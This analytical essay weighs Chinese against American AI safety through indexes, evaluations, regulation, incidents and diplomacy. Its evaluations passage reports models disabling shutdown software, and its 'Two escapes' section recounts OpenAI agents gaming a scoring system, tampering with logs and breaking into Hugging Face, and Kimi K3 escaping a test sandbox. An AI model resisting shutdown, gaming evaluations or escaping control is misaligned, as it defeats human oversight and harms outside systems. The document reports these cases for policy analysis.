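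At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Zhipu joined American and European companies in pledging to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Two years later the Future of Life Institute found that none of the three Chinese companies, including Zhipu, had published one, and its reviewers described their deference to government guidance as "complete passivity". The institute's index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is roughly how the leader behaves in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

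The ranking gives some support to the argument about second place, but for companies rather than countries. The three frontier developers have the best grades, and xAI and Mistral, which aren't Chinese, do as badly as DeepSeek. Companies that are behind may be cutting corners to catch up. Or the leaders may test more because they have more money and more dangerous models. Since all three Chinese companies are behind, the index can't separate the effect of being Chinese from that of trailing.

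### How the models behave

Test results are better evidence than documents of whether a model is safe to use. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He also notes that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests about cyberattacks less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. These differences are large, but they concern one company, and R1 dates from January 2025. A more permissive model is also mainly a problem of misuse, whereas Drexel and Kelley were concerned about accidents.

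Remler takes some of his data on cyber abilities from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that runs a platform for monitoring leading Chinese, American and European models. The platform tests the models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry and for signs of loss of control, and compares those abilities with the models' safeguards. So at least one Chinese organisation does the kind of monitoring that Drexel and Kelley wanted the United States to do.

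A newer test by another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, is more relevant to accidents. The group ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026, without funding or special access from the company. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software 39 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent. In another test it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. American models have done similar things. Palisade Research, a group in California, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script.

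Chinese companies then changed their practice noticeably in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, lists several steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of the most severe risks.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside test of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
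- Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

Thorbecke doubts that this will be enough, and a commissioned test is of little use to outsiders unless the company publishes the result and acts on it. She attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, including plans for new legislation. The speed of the change still weakens the 2023 essay's argument. If Chinese developers were careless because decades of censorship had formed a culture without fear of technology, their behavior would probably not have changed much in a single season. They seem instead to have been behind on safety, with few reasons to catch up until recently.

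### Two escapes

The most serious known AI incident of 2026 began in an American laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an American safety group, investigated with help from another, Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate isolated environments had been using an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

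Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, and OpenAI said the following week that one of its unreleased models was responsible. OpenAI initially described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Hiding the answers better would not remove that reason for breaking in, so it might not prevent a similar incident.

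The investigation had limits too. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week, according to the copy of METR's report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact what they published, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they noted. One reader of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected to the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access American investigators get after a plane crash. Even so, outsiders examined the incident and published embarrassing findings within two months. No Chinese developer is known to have allowed anything similar.

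China's best-known incident is much milder. In August an American firm, Frontier Security, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a cybersecurity testing environment, reached the open internet and looked for help there. The British government's AI Security Institute had built the environment, but the finding was the firm's own, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026) compares Kimi to a student who finds the exam answers lying on a table, and the American models to burglars breaking into a vault. Frontier Security took the escape as a sign of insufficient cyber controls. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising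 security concerns* (2026).

These incidents suggest that AI accidents currently start where companies run many of the most capable agents, which is mostly in the United States. They provide little evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory would be more careful with the same systems. Kimi K3 may have done less damage because it was less capable. It scored 32.2 percent overall when British and American government institutes tested it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

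Outsiders were also the first to disclose both incidents. Hugging Face, which had been attacked, had its own reasons to go public. Frontier Security could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had made the model available to everyone. Chinese companies often do this, which partly makes up for how little they publish about safety. Neither route would reveal an accident with an unreleased model inside a Chinese laboratory if it harmed nobody outside. The lack of reports of such accidents is therefore weak evidence that they do not happen.

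### Does China's lag make it safer?

Drexel and Kelley expected critics to object that China was behind in the riskiest systems. They pointed to copying in response, and added that modifying someone else's model can bring out dangerous abilities that nobody anticipated.

The size of the lag depends on the measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog, but developers choose which benchmarks to publish. The gap was much larger on the government cyber tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes a lag that could grow to nine months, partly because American companies are cracking down on copying of their models' outputs. American laboratories also have stronger systems that they have not released, so the real lag is probably greater than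 any comparison of public models suggests.

A lag of several months offers some protection, because defenders have time to fix weaknesses that the leading models find, and the first accident with a new ability is more likely to be American. But the lag only delays the danger. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. A nine-month lag would bring a similar ability to Chinese models by early 2027 or so.

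The essay was largely right about copying, though it did not foresee how freely Chinese companies would then give away their own models. Remler points out that further training can strip even strong safeguards from an open-weight model at minimal cost, and that nobody can cut off a user who runs it on private machines. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, likewise sees the popularity of Chinese open models as exposing the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Because these models can be modified anywhere, an accident with a modified Chinese model could begin in Ohio or Lagos. Chinese developers would share the blame for releasing the model, but Chinese censorship and career incentives would have little to do with how the accident unfolded.

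Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But the risks grow with the models' abilities, and policy analysts told Shen for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that Beijing might soon change its approach. Alibaba avoids the problem by keeping its strongest model closed. Moonshot promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro, so its decision is harder to judge. Users will need real effort to restore the model's cyber skills if Moonshot removed them, but if it only trained the model to refuse, they can probably undo that training easily.

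## Whether China's AI rules reduce the danger

Drexel and Kelley dismissed China's AI rules in two sentences, which made that part of their argument easy to criticize. When their essay appeared in May 2023, China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022) and on synthetic audio and video (since January 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, had also published draft rules on generative AI. The final version, which took effect that August, requires companies to undergo a government security assessment before opening a chatbot to the public. No American law required such an assessment in 2023. Federal testing of advanced models in the United States was still voluntary in mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

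A government that can block an AI model's release can stop a dangerous one, even if it created that power for another purpose. Collin Hogue-Spears argues in Compliance Week that China published its release "gate" in 2023 and would need only a short list of additions to handle models with serious hacking abilities. Chinese regulators do use their powers. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, pointed out in a 2025 Time op-ed that they had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market.

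Drexel and Kelley, and later Remler, objected that the rules exist mainly to serve the state. A censor's test could still catch a dangerous product by accident, so the contents of the tests matter.

### What a company must do before launch

The generative AI rules require an assessment for services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, set out the technical details in February 2024, and they became a national standard the following year. In the 2024 version, a company has to:

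1. **Check its training data.** Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content.
2. **Test the model's answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and tries at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.
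3. **Submit a security assessment.** The CAC's provincial office reviews the results, and officials can question the model themselves before the case goes to Beijing.
4. **Register the algorithm**, describing its purpose and how it works.
5. **Supervise the service after launch.** The company labels AI-generated content, handles complaints, and stops and reports illegal output.

The data checks and answer tests could help against misuse by amateurs, such as someone asking a chatbot how to make a poison. But 17 of the 31 risks concern banned content (mostly political) or discrimination, and the rest include unfair business practices, privacy violations and unreliable medical answers. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive humans, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these dangers. The tests also measure a model's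 answers rather than its abilities, so a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents passes even if it could design one.

The assessment and registration help more against accidents with popular products, because officials know who runs each service and can quickly order it offline. This might stop a fault from growing into a catastrophe.

None of the five steps would have prevented an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal evaluation. China's generative AI rules exempt research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The rules also don't cover weapons or trading systems, though financial regulators have their own rules on automated trading.

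A newer regulation partly fills the gap. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The measures are binding and cover research, so they could in principle stop a dangerous experiment. But the first reviewer is usually the developer's own committee, and He Jiankui got around ethics review by forging documents.

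### The turn towards catastrophic risk

Since 2024 Chinese officials have written a good deal about catastrophic risk, though little of it binds developers.

| Date | Measure | Binding? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | No | A scenario in which AI competes with humans for control |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | On officials | AI safety appears alongside pandemics and cyberattacks |
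| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | No | A principle of preventing loss of control |
| September 2025 | Guidelines on AI emergencies | No | A way to classify and grade incidents |
| January 2026 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but with no new duties for AI developers | A general commitment to AI safety |
| April 2026 | Ethics review measures | Yes | Review of AI research projects |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | No | Developers should be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour |
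| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | No | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | No | Concern about self-improving AI, and a scheme for managing agents |
| October 2026 | Export limits | Draft, though companies must already register some transfers | Possible limits on deploying some models abroad |
| Undated | National AI law | Planned | Possible duties over a system's whole life |

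Loss of control entered the frameworks in 2024, as a Reuters report in The Straits Times says, although Thorbecke credits the 2026 version with adding it. The 2024 version included the possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario. It also added the principle of preventing loss of control, which TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps. The new element in 2026 is a passage in the preface about whether the speed and direction of AI's self-improvement could escape human control. The same document calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

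Such guidance can matter more in China than its legal status suggests. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second framework as non-binding but says it may preview technical standards and regulations. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators could judge companies against the 2026 framework, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The chatbot tests set a precedent. They also began as a committee document, and companies follow them because regulators look for them at registration. TC260 has not yet written a comparable test for loss of control.

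Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai raised the political standing of AI safety. In *Forum*, a collection of comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Arcesati considers it his first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. She does not think it shows that he shares Western researchers' worry about models with the wrong goals, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

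The export proposal of 16 October covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The controls would apply to deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology. They would not cover access through apps and websites or anything already public, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that write malicious software on their own. But the list also includes solar technology, so protecting Chinese know-how was probably at least as important. Export controls would also do nothing about an accident inside China. Beijing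 may separately introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, and that would be more relevant to safety.

A national AI law could make some of the guidance mandatory, but China has yet to pass one. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe". Officials have since announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle, according to Thorbecke. Several groups of legal scholars have published drafts. Nanjing University scholars released one in April that is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations.

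### How the rules work in practice

The removal of 3,500 products shows that Chinese regulators enforce their rules, but also that thousands of products had reached the market without complying. The rules are therefore easier to evade than the legal text suggests. Enforcement in China often comes in campaigns, and this one dealt largely with unregistered services and tools for faking faces and voices, so it is poor evidence that anyone was checking for catastrophic risks.

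*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026) gives the best recent account of attitudes to AI safety in China, based on meetings around the Shanghai conference. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators were still mostly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content, while leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". Paul Triolo was more hopeful, and thought Chinese thinking about safety had changed a great deal in a year. The two accounts are compatible, because Triolo was describing research institutes more than companies. Both rest on conversations, and people who talk to foreign visitors at conferences may not be typical.

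Other evidence supports Graylin. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese developers worry less about future dangerous abilities than about breaking rules on political content, which could put them out of business. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Even an official at the CAC's technical centre, Wang Zhiwei, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails and contaminated training data. His remarks, reported in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), are hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2023 rules are already sufficient.

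China also lacks an agency with both the skill and the authority to test the most advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skill, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions rather than a testing agency, and it mainly represents China in discussions abroad. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese in its first year. The United States has a similar problem, since its main testing centre cannot block a release.

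Voluntary pledges haven't made up for this. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely resembled the international ones made in Seoul, but DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. Tencent, Moonshot and others made improvements in the autumn of 2026 without any new binding requirement, so regulation contributed to them at most indirectly.

Chinese research on AI safety has grown much faster than regulation. The consultancy Concordia AI tracks it in a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and released the 2026 edition of its annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July. Its database holds more than 700 technical safety papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their loss-of-control safety stagnated. This could happen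 if companies work on what regulators test, but the figures include Western models, so Chinese rules cannot fully explain it.

### Does the party's desire for control help?

Thorbecke gives a reason to expect Beijing to do more than its current rules do. She argues that the party is obsessed with control and has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they could threaten its grip on power. Unlike most arguments for Chinese caution, this one does not depend on goodwill. The party doesn't tolerate independent newspapers, so it is unlikely to welcome a superintelligence outside its control.

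But when Chinese security officials write about control, they mostly mean control over people. Lee describes a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that sets out six categories of AI risk. The first is hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and Chen's remedies include stronger party leadership and tighter governance of online information. Other parts of the government want AI adopted quickly. Official targets are for the use of AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which means connecting many systems before anyone knows how they fail.

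The leadership's interests also differ from those of the officials below it. National leaders had good reason to want an early warning from Wuhan in December 2019, and they didn't get a proper one. Graylin reports that regional leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. An official who delays a local company's new model would do worse on at least two of these, and one who reports an accident might do worse on all four. Until AI accidents count against officials' promotion, as workplace deaths did under the death ceilings, the party's desire for control will probably have much less effect in a provincial laboratory than in Beijing.

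Some rules do address the reporting of bad news. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. A break-in by an AI system would presumably count. The emergency guidelines of September 2025 add a scheme for grading AI incidents but do not explicitly address the most advanced systems, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Wuhan's doctors also had a direct reporting system, so the value of these channels depends on whether people use them when the news would embarrass a superior.

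### Racing, chips and talks

The quality of Chinese regulation matters in Washington mostly because of what people think it implies for American policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America should slow down before it builds something uncontrollable, but can't unless China does, and China won't. Tse objects to a similar argument, that America needn't care about safety because China doesn't. He thinks it provides an excuse for a reckless race.

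Tse is right that China does not ignore AI safety, but the measures he cites are weaker in practice than on paper. The assessments mostly test content, and the emergency plan mentions AI but does not show that anyone is ready. His argument also does little to rebut the reasoning Thompson describes, because a government can take safety seriously and still refuse to slow down. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering".

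Drexel's 2025 case for outcompeting China requires only that Chinese developers handle dangerous systems worse than American ones do, and that an American lead puts fewer such systems in Chinese hands. It could hold even if Beijing does not ignore safety. The second condition is doubtful, because Chinese laboratories have kept building while behind, and a faster American effort adds hazardous work in the United States, where the worst known escape happened. A larger lead would reduce the total danger if American companies used it to take precautions, or if American products replaced riskier Chinese ones abroad. Drexel's scepticism about limited agreements is easier to defend, since neither side can yet verify much.

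Chip controls are the main tool for keeping China behind. Graylin's Chinese contacts said the controls make Chinese laboratories less safe, because a company short of computing power will cut corners on testing. This is plausible, but the contacts have an obvious interest in saying so, and a laboratory with more chips might use them to train a more powerful model instead. Tests usually need far less computing power than training. If testing capacity were the problem, American or neutral institutions could offer remote access to chips for evaluations alone.

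The 2026 talks between the United States and China opened channels for communication but set no limits on AI. At their Beijing summit in May, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI, the first since a single round in Geneva in 2024. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow AI development, and Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". After they met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

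The incident channel is the most useful of these results for the dangers that Drexel and Kelley describe, because it could shorten the time between an accident in one country and a response in the other. It requires little trust and no agreement about the pace of development. Some people at the Shanghai conference had proposed a shared vocabulary for incidents and common thresholds for reporting them, citing the 1972 agreement that helped the American and Soviet navies avoid collisions. The two governments will need something similar, or each will decide for itself which incidents to report. The channel also depends on local Chinese officials reporting accidents upwards, because the officials who use it can pass on only what they know.
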